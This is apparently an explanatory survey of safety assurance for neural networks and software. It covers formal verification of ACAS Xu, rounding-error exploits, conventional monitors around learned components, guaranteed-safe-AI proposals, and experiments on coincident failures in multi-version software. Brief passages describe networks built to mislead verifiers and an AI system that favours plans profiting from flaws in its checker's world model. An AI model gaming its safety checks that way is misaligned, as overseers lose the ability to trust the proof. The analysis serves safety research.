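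The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Engineers can write exact specifications for such a network. For example, it must never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

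Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a method for proving such properties. Each network has 300 internal units that calculate

ReLU(x) = max(0, x),

so a unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an engineer knew which units were in which condition, the whole network would reduce to simple linear equations. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

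The Reluplex method searches for an input that would violate the property. It splits a unit, considering each of its two conditions separately, only when it can't make progress otherwise. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If the method shows that no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the specified range, including those between test points.

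| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
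| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each property | Proved for all |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 failures in the second row came from a fault in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable. The last failure was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network. Retraining produces a new network, so engineers would have to repeat every proof for it.

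Proving every property would still not have shown that the aircraft stay apart. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on successive pieces of advice and on how the aircraft move between them. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with an analysis of that movement.

### Unsafe encounters

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters. They required that two aircraft starting more than ten nautical miles apart never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft turned the moment the advice changed, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

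They started from the collisions and worked backwards. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice needed to lead to the collision. They repeated this for each earlier second. If any sequence of positions led back to a permitted starting position, they had found an unsafe encounter. If every sequence ended before reaching one, the system was safe.

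To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks. Rounding changes the system slightly, so they replayed any unsafe encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came when the intruder's bearing passed from −180 degrees to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range.

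Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when the aircraft using it flew between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another collision using the original networks.

For comparison, they simulated random encounters, choosing speeds and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters included 17 unsafe ones on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so a batch had a 93 percent chance of containing none. In 150 million encounters of this second kind, the simulation found no collision in which the aircraft using the system flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the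 backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

These networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. The simulation does not give a collision rate, because real aircraft do not meet at evenly distributed speeds and angles. But one genuine counterexample is enough to refute a correctness claim, and the refutation is stronger because the networks failed even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors. The proof for high speeds is weaker because it relies on the same assumptions and so does not cover an intruder that turns.

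### Rounding errors in a verified network

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In a common number format, a computer that rounds down gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ if it calculates from left to right, but gets the right answer, 1, if it does the subtraction first. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their tool used rounded arithmetic. They checked that the accumulated error stayed small, but could not guarantee the results.

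Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this gap can matter. They worked with networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, not with ACAS Xu. They darkened an image until a verification tool only just reported that the network was robust around it. They then took the neighbouring image that came closest to getting a different label. They changed its pixels at random, by less than a millionth of the brightness range, until rounding errors made the network give it a different label, although the tool had reported that no neighbouring image would get one.

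Whether a proof holds also depends on how the finished product runs the network. Different chips and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, and some change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verification tool the researchers tested. Making a tool's arithmetic exact would not help, because the product would still use rounded arithmetic.

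Szász and colleagues deliberately built their networks to fail, and Jia and Rinard had to search for images very close to a decision boundary. A developer who trusts the source of her network has less to fear, because rounding normally changes an answer only when two scores are almost equal. She can require the winning score to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, but she must calculate that error for the actual hardware. *Fixed-point* arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, can make the calculation easier.

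Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem differently, by running the networks instead of analysing their equations. The result holds for the aircraft only if its computer does the arithmetic exactly as the test computer did.

### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and that the organisers set 16 regular and nine extended groups of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they handled larger problems.

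A tool can report that a property is true, false or undecided. Many current tools calculate the range of values that each layer of a network can produce. This is fast, but the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units each copy the same input, which is between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a tool that uses only each unit's range will calculate that it could be anything from −1 to 1.

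The tool can improve the estimate by splitting the problem into pieces. If it considers x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately, the calculated range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Graphics processors can work through many pieces quickly, which has made verification much more efficient. But the number of pieces can double with every input or unit that the tool has to split, and a camera image has millions of inputs.

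In a June 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that methods for guaranteeing robustness work only for relatively simple systems and not for a self-driving car's object detector. The competitions show steady work on speed and scale, but even faster tools would still lack a definition of a pedestrian.

### A simple monitor around an untrusted component

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes learned components more reliable, but they think it is not yet feasible to assure that such a component is free of faults. Their main strategy is therefore to trust it as little as possible and add a conventionally built monitor. The monitor has to deal only with situations that actually arise, and engineers can prove that it works without analysing the learned component.

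Their simplest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A network can fly it in any way, while the monitor checks its position with an ordinary navigation system. At 50 metres a second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the aircraft has a turning radius of about 440 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary, the monitor must take over at least that far away, plus a margin for wind and position errors. This rule is short enough for engineers to verify completely.

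The monitor must perceive the world too, however, and its task becomes much harder when safety depends on more than the vehicle's own position.

| System | What the monitor must perceive | Prospects for conventional assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace | Its own position | Good |
| Shuttle on a track closed to other traffic | Mainly its own position and speed | Good |
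| Car with automatic emergency braking as the backup | Any solid object ahead | Possible, but the backup misses many dangers |
| Car with a monitor that checks every manoeuvre | All road users, signs and lane markings | Poor, because the monitor needs machine learning |

A car's monitor could check each planned manoeuvre against rules that engineers have proved safe. But if the monitor relies on the car's main network to detect what is on the road, the check will not account for a pedestrian the network fails to detect.

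Even when a self-driving car's sensors detect a pedestrian, the car's model of its surroundings may not represent her in a usable form. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on those predictions could have approved the car's course.

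A separate monitor that uses radar and no machine learning avoids this dependence but is crude. It may brake hard for a cardboard box, and it does little about a car approaching from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. Only some of these categories are forward collisions, and braking is not always the right response.

They propose a compromise with several layers. A second learned system, focused on safety, would handle most of the main network's mistakes smoothly, and the conventional monitor would act only as a last resort. The proof would cover only the monitor, while the second system would need just enough evidence to show that it keeps emergency stops tolerably rare. They also suggest having several conventional monitors, each designed for one setting, such as a motorway or slow traffic. Another component would then have to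 recognise the setting and select the right monitor, and engineers would have to assure that component too.

These layers make emergency stops less frequent, but they do not enable the last monitor to detect more kinds of danger. For a car on an open road, the claim that a collision cannot happen would still depend on learned perception. The approach is much stronger where designers can simplify the task, for example by giving a shuttle its own track.

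### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to far more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
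- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Bak and Tran's analysis is a small-scale example of this approach. Its world model is a set of equations for two aircraft, its specification is a minimum separation of 500 feet, and its verifier is the backward search. For an AI system that manages a power grid or designs medicines, the world model would have to be far larger. The guarantee could also be an upper limit on a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of a blackout.

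Scale is an obstacle, since Reluplex took days for networks with 300 units each and the largest AI models have billions of parameters. However, engineers may not need to analyse the model. The AI system could produce a plan or a program together with a proof that it is safe, and a small, conventional program could check the proof. Checking a proof is usually easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Bloomfield and Rushby support the same idea for plans, schedules and software, because it does not matter how the AI system produced a result if an assured tool can verify it.

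They also point out a limit. A design may be so original that the checking tool's model does not cover it, as when a lopsided aeroplane defeats an aerodynamic simulator. This leads to a more serious objection, which concerns the world model itself. The guarantee really has the form

P(harm) ≤ P(harm according to the world model) + P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters).

The proof limits only the first term, and the second is likely to be large wherever people are involved. Bloomfield and Rushby note that sensors detect physical objects, but much of what people deal with is thoughts, intentions and human creations such as laws. An AI system that gives advice or negotiates contracts could do most of its harm through these things, which nobody has equations for.

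Engineers can allow for ignorance by making the world model permissive enough to include everything people might conceivably do, but then almost no action may be provably safe. Suppose the model allows any pedestrian to run in any direction at 3 metres a second. A car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 4 metres. The car could therefore never pass within 4 metres of anyone at that speed, which would rule out most city streets.

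The specification raises the same problem as "detect every pedestrian", since nobody has a formula for harm. If the specification omits one way of hurting people, the proof can be valid and the system still dangerous. Such gaps might also be more likely to matter in a powerful AI system than in ordinary software, which does not search for weak points in its own proof. If the AI system searches millions of plans for the most profitable one that passes the check, it will tend to favour any plan that profits from a mistake in the world model.

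Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. That seems fair for systems that interact freely with people. The approach is more credible for tasks where engineers already have a good model and an exact specification, such as writing a program to control two valves. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, but engineers would still have to find out how quickly the valves close.

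## Experiments on separately written programs

Engineers who cannot prove that a program is correct can have several teams write separate versions of it and run them together. Computer scientists proposed this method, called *multi-version programming* or N-version programming, in the late 1970s. The teams work from the same specification but do not consult each other. Every version receives the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. Unlike copies of one program, which share all its design faults, three separately written versions may have different faults, so two correct versions can outvote one that is wrong.

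### The case for voting

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so if the versions are independent, the probability is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹².

Butler and Finelli apply this to a program that handles one input a second. Each version alone would fail about every 12 days. If the versions failed independently, the three together would fail about once in 10,000 years. Without independence, the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

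Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe other savings that advocates hoped for. Testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every answer on which they agreed, without working out the correct answer. Each version could also be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and somebody suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input, which nobody had rigorously tested. Engineers were already using the method. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when the results differed.

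### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To do so it checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

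The researchers checked the answers against those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. It came from an earlier study, where it had run on several million test cases, and they reviewed it again after translating it into Pascal, the language the students used. Each program produced 241 results per input, and it failed if any of them differed from the gold program's or if it crashed. A fault that the gold program shared with all the others would have gone undetected, but it would have been another shared failure and so would have strengthened the conclusion.

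The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs, each representing an unusual event on the radar. They estimated that this equaled about twenty years of use. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input.

Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. The table compares the observed number of joint failures with the number expected from the individual failure rates if the programs failed independently.

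| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | About 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | Fewer than 1 |
| Total | 1,255 | About 127 |

Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The total number of simultaneous failures was ten times what independence predicted, and about 100 standard deviations above it. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

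Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. A system that used this pair would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, the programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Three such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The specification was clear on this point, so the programmers had made the same mistake in geometry.

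### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers their objections.

The critics called the programming casual classroom work and said 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the finished programs were more reliable than those from any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They agreed that such testing would not be enough for life-critical software, but nobody had shown that more rigorous development would make the failures independent. All the university experiments used students. One of the Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional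 experience, but that programmer's program still had faults that made it fail on the same inputs as a Virginia student's program.

Avizienis and his colleagues also cited their own study, in which teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. The 82 faults that they removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Conversely, programs that share a fault may rarely fail together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

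Another objection was that when two versions give different wrong answers, the voter accepts neither. This matters for a railway, which can stop its trains when two programs give different answers, so only identical wrong answers are dangerous. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working, so in that case Knight and Leveson were right to count any failure of the majority as a failure of the system.

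The strongest reply came from a larger experiment led by NASA, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 versions using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The results were again inconsistent with the versions failing independently. The table compares this experiment with two others, using figures from Knight and Leveson.

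| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18 times |
| Kelly's UCLA study | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | About 1.4 times |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | About 30 times |

Kelly may have chosen his inputs to be difficult, so his figures are hard to compare with the others. In both large experiments, three versions were better than one, but the versions were further from independence in one experiment than in the other. If every version had the average failure rate and failed independently, the failure rate for three versions in the NASA experiment would be about 0.0001, and the observed rate was twice that. For Knight and Leveson's programs it would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the observed rate was 27 times that.

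### Why difficult inputs make programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by people who never communicate should still be expected to fail together. They imagined all the versions that programmers might write from a given specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of those versions that would fail on it. θ is 0 for an easy input that every version handles correctly, and 0.1 for an input on which one version in ten fails.

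Choose two versions at random, separately from each other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation the inputs vary, so the overall probability is the average of θ² over the operational profile. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

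P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average failure probability of a single version, so its square is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies at all, two versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

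Suppose one input in 1,000 defeats a tenth of all versions and the rest defeat none. The average version fails on 0.001 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, of inputs, and independence would put the joint failure probability at 10⁻⁸. But both versions fail only on the hard inputs, where the probability is 0.1 × 0.1. The true figure is therefore

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵,

which is 1,000 times higher. When one version has just failed, the input must have been a hard one, so the chance that the other has failed too is one in ten instead of one in 10,000. Three versions with a vote would fail on 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ of inputs, less than four times better than a single version.

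Adding versions makes the system more reliable, but slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, no version fails on about 99 percent of inputs, a tenth of versions fail on the hardest inputs, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Engineers would need 17 versions to get the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per input, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently.

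If more than half of all versions fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote worse. When 60 percent fail, a single version is wrong 60 percent of the time and a vote among three is wrong 65 percent of the time. A vote among a very large number of versions would almost always be wrong.

These results are averages over randomly chosen versions, and a particular pair can do much better. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the 162 possible pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program. In 72 pairs, at least one program had never failed, so the pair had no joint failures. In another 54, both programs had failed but never on the same input. The other 36 pairs failed together more often than independence predicts, often enough to make the average over all 162 pairs about 30 times worse than independence.

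### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. An input that is hard for teams using method A may then be easy for teams using method B. With θ_A and θ_B for the two difficulties, the same reasoning gives

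P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If no input is hard for both methods, the versions never fail together.

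In the earlier example, suppose each method has its own set of hard inputs, again one in 1,000, and each hard input causes a tenth of the versions written by that method to fail. If the two sets do not overlap, the probability that a version from each method fails on the same input is zero. If the sets share half their inputs, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only twice as good as using one method for both versions. To match the probability for independent failures, the methods must share no more than one in 1,000 of their hard inputs.

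Engineers therefore have good reason to require teams to use different methods, not just to work separately. But they cannot know in advance how much the difficulties of those methods overlap, and Popov and colleagues think it prudent to assume that joint failures will be more frequent than they would be if the programs failed independently. Using different languages and algorithms also does not protect against a mistake in the shared requirements, such as the one behind the dive of Qantas Flight 72.

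Keeping teams apart can even make such mistakes more likely. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus used separately written software on the A320, A330 and A340, but certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant computers.

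### Why testing cannot establish independence

The experiments could refute independence because the programs failed often enough for researchers to observe joint failures. Butler and Finelli point out that such a test is impossible for the systems where the independence assumption is most needed. In their earlier example, two programs each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, although independence predicts 10⁻¹⁰.

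In 100 years of continuous testing, or 876,000 hours, each version would fail about nine times, which would give the engineers a fair estimate of its failure rate. The expected number of joint failures would be 0.09, so the engineers would have a 92 percent chance of seeing none. If they saw none, they could conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95 percent confidence, only that the joint rate was below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, even though a century without a joint failure would look like good evidence of independence. The test would have to last more than three million years to support the predicted joint rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

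A two-out-of-three vote fails whenever any two versions fail on the same input and their wrong answers prevent a correct majority. On the cautious assumption that every joint failure defeats the vote, the system is at least as likely to fail as any two versions are to fail together. If the system's failure rate must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour, the joint failure rate of every pair must stay within that limit too. Testing pairs instead of the whole system therefore still means testing for a rate too low to observe.

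A formula might predict joint failures from the failure rates of the individual versions. Assuming independence gives one such formula, and a better one might allow for some dependence. But no physical law supplies the formula, and experiments can check it only on programs that fail fairly often. Experiments that could disprove a formula on those programs still cannot confirm it for ultrareliable software. Butler and Finelli calculate that confirming it would require testing many multi-version systems for over 100,000 years each.

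This argument does not show that very reliable versions are dependent. They might be closer to independence than the students' programs, or they might be further from it because the faults that survive careful testing may be subtle ones that many people miss. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found some support for the second possibility in a study of eight versions, where extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Their result is still only weak evidence about software that fails once in 100,000 hours.

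### A real gain of unknown size

If a system is safe as long as either of two versions works, it cannot be less reliable than the better of the two. Experience in service also gives the method weak support. Littlewood and colleagues reported in 2001 that several safety-critical systems had used separately written software without any reported catastrophe due to a software design fault. Versions had sometimes disagreed in operation, but a temporary hardware fault can cause a disagreement, and nobody could tell how many accidents the second version had prevented.

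Part of the gain from writing separate programs does not depend on their failing independently. Popov and colleagues consider two separate projects, each with a 68 percent chance of producing a version that will almost certainly never fail in service. If one project's success does not affect the other's, the chance that both fall short is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10 percent. The chance that at least one version is good enough is therefore about 90 percent, even if two faulty versions would always fail together. This argument requires that the projects really are separate, that their shared requirements are right, and that somebody can justify the 68 percent. A two-out-of-three vote needs two good versions, so each project must have an 80 percent chance of success to give about the same result.

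Cost used to be a major obstacle because each additional version has to be written and checked. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so cheap that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model wrote all of them, its habitual mistakes could make most versions likely to fail on the same inputs, and adding more versions to the vote would not protect against those failures. Even when people write the programs, engineers have to ask whether the money would be better spent on verifying one version thoroughly.

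The improvement also depends on how many inputs it is measured over. In Knight and Leveson's data, Popov and colleagues found that a pair with one program from each university was 64 times less likely than a single program to fail on the next input. Over 10,000 inputs, the pair was only ten times less likely to fail at least once. Over an unlimited period, it was only 3.5 times less likely, because every pair with a common fault would eventually fail.

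Engineers cannot safely apply any of these ratios to better software. Suppose two new versions are each 100 times as reliable as the students' programs. If the pair again fails 64 times less often than one version, its failure probability will be about 10⁻⁷ per input. If it again fails 30 times more often than independence would predict, that probability will be about 10⁻⁹. Both predictions come from the same experiment, and Popov and colleagues know of no theory for choosing between them.

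## Whether learned components fail independently

Often the only practical backup for a neural network is a second neural network, because no conventional program can do the same job. The pair can be much safer than one network only if the second usually works in the situations where the first fails. Training can give both networks the same faults. These faults cannot come from a programmer's mistake in geometry, as some did in Knight and Leveson's programs, because nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand.

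### Why two networks make the same mistakes

Networks that learn from the same examples may also learn the same mistakes. To train an object detector, people draw a box around each object in an image and name it. The National Academies committee lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong names among the causes of error. If the annotators overlook people half hidden behind parked vans, every network trained on those images learns to treat such people as background. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are so large that another AI system often does the labelling. A second set of images may then have the same gap if the same system labelled both.

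A network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature when its training labels are correct. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A second network of a different design could easily learn the same shortcut from the same photographs, because snow does predict bears in those photographs.

Developers often start from a *pretrained* network, one already trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their own task. Two companies with no contact may therefore sell products built on the same network, with the same weaknesses.

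Most networks also have similar objectives. Training usually minimises the average error, and a small improvement on common cases reduces that error more than a large improvement on very rare ones. Two networks with different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) can therefore both fail to learn the same rare cases.

Some situations are missing from everyone's data. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt, for example, that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. They add that such cases do not become scarcer as engineers work through them. A novelty detector, which warns that an input is unlike the training data, may not help. The National Academies committee explains that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in some other feature, a detector that uses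 the network's features will miss it too.

Finally, some inputs are hard for any method. A distant pedestrian in fog may appear as only a few grey pixels, which could equally be a post. Eckhardt and Lee's result on varying difficulty applies to networks as well as programs, so inputs like these would cause joint failures even if two networks shared no training data.

### What a second kind of sensor changes

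Engineers can give the second network a different sensor, such as radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. This removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others.

| Shared cause | Effect of replacing a second camera with radar or lidar |
|---|---|
| Weak or ambiguous signal | Removed where darkness or weather affects only one sensor, but a child behind a van may be hidden from all of them |
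| Mistakes in the labels | Remains if people label the camera images and software copies the labels to the other sensor's data |
| Pretrained parts | Mostly removed, because a network for photographs cannot read raw radar data |
| Objective that favours common cases | Remains |
| Situations missing from the data | Remains if the same test cars recorded both sensors on the same trips |

The Uber test car in the 2018 crash described earlier had cameras, radar and lidar. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar system first classified the woman as a vehicle, and the lidar system then changed its classification several times, ending with a bicycle. The sensors detected her, but their software did not classify her consistently.

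Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a backup safety system, with its own sensors or at least its own perception software, that detects objects without classifying them and keeps the car a cautious distance from each. Such a system cannot repeat the main network's classification errors. However, its model of the surroundings will sometimes differ from the main one, and engineers find it hard to manage two models without false alarms. Mobileye also uses separate sensing channels in its cars.

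Measuring how often a camera network and a radar network fail together is harder than comparing their outputs. If the reference labels come from the camera images, an object that the annotators could not see counts as absent, so when both networks miss it, no failure is recorded. Testers need a reference that depends on neither sensor, such as a track with targets at surveyed positions.

### Measures of dependence

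Suppose testers show 1,000 images to two networks, A and B.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Each network is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 images, or 10 percent. The *joint failure rate*, the fraction of images on which both are wrong, is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent. If the system fails only when both networks fail, the safety case needs this rate.

Independence would predict a joint failure rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The *ratio to the independent prediction* is therefore 4.

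*Error consistency*, written κ, compares how often the networks are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's judgements. If the networks' accuracies are p_A and p_B, the overlap expected by chance is

c_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

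The observed overlap, c_obs, is (840 + 40)/1,000, or 0.88. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp) = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33.

Independent errors give a κ of 0, and errors on exactly the same inputs give 1. A negative κ means the networks tend to fail on different inputs.

If two networks each fail with probability p, these definitions imply that

P(both fail) = p² + κp(1 − p).

When p is tiny, this is close to p² + κp, so κ plays the same role as the beta factor for redundant computers. Even a small κ can therefore make joint failure much more likely. In Butler and Finelli's example, two programs fail together 1,000 times more often than independence predicts, yet κ is only 0.01.

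Researchers also measure how often two networks give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If networks A and B choose the same label on 24 of their 40 joint failures, their agreement rate is 60 percent. This rate matters when a system raises an alarm only if the two outputs differ, because identical mistakes go undetected. It does not measure how often both networks are wrong.

### Image classifiers

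Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. Across all 2,145 pairs, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent (κ of about 0.6). Two classifiers with this rate of agreement and the group's average accuracy of 75.6 percent would both be wrong on about 17 percent of images, nearly three times the 6 percent expected if their errors were independent.

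*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, in a given pair, the more accurate classifier rarely mislabels an image that the less accurate one labels correctly. A less accurate classifier of the same kind would therefore make a poor backup.

Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks and a group of volunteers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, on unusual pictures such as line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On the pictures with mismatched textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and was 0.71 between ResNet-50, a standard network, and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. The highest value in the study, 0.79, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different design families.

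The κ between ResNet-50 and people was only 0.07, so on these pictures a person would have been a much more independent check on a network than another network was. A human check helps only where someone has time to look at the picture.

All 16 networks were trained on ImageNet, so the study could not show whether different training data would help. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested this with 82 models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They paired a ResNet-50 that was right on 76.5 percent of images with networks of similar accuracy that differed from it in more and more ways. They reported how often only one network of a pair was right, and the other columns are calculated from that figure and the two networks' accuracies.

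| How the second network differed | Only one right | Both wrong | Ratio to the independent prediction | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting point only | 8.5% | 19.4% | 3.5 | 0.76 |
| Architecture (EfficientNet-B0) | 11.4% | 17.6% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Training objective (SimCLR) | 12.8% | 17.6% | 3.1 | 0.65 |
| Objective and images (CLIP-S) | 16.9% | 15.5% | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| Objective and images (ALIGN-ZS) | 23.0% | 12.5% | 2.2 | 0.37 |

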